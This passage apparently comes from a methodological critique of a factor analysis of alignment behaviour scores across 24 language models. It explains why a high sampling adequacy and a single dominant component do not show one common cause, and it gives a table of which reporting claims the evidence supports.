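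A large set of models or a correlation matrix well suited to factor analysis would not make up for missing experiments. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reports a sampling adequacy of .942, conventionally labelled "marvelous", but this shows only that the data suit factor analysis. Petrova and Burden could not compute the usual adequacy tests because they had fewer models than behaviours.

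All the figures for the component come from 24 models, many of which share developers and training methods. The intervals given here assume that the models are independent, so they are probably too narrow.

### How to report the result

"Alignment behaves as a unified construct" could mean that the scores correlate, or that one thing in the models causes the correlation. Readers will often take it the second way, especially next to a comparison with g. The sentences below state the four claims separately. Square brackets mark what a researcher would have to fill in from new evidence.

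| Claim | Model sentence | Does the evidence license it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "In 24 models, one principal component captured 60.2 per cent of the variance in 37 behaviour scores, which came mainly from one AI judge." | Yes |
| Disposition | "Models with higher component scores also behaved better in [situations outside the battery], beyond what their capability predicted." | Not yet; nobody has tested this component outside its battery |
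| Common cause | "Changing [a property of the models] shifted the behaviours together, in proportion to their loadings." | No; the study changed nothing in the models |
| Goal | "Low-scoring models act to bring about [an outcome], switch to other means when one is blocked, and stop once the outcome is secure." | No; the study names no outcome, and its authors do not make this claim |
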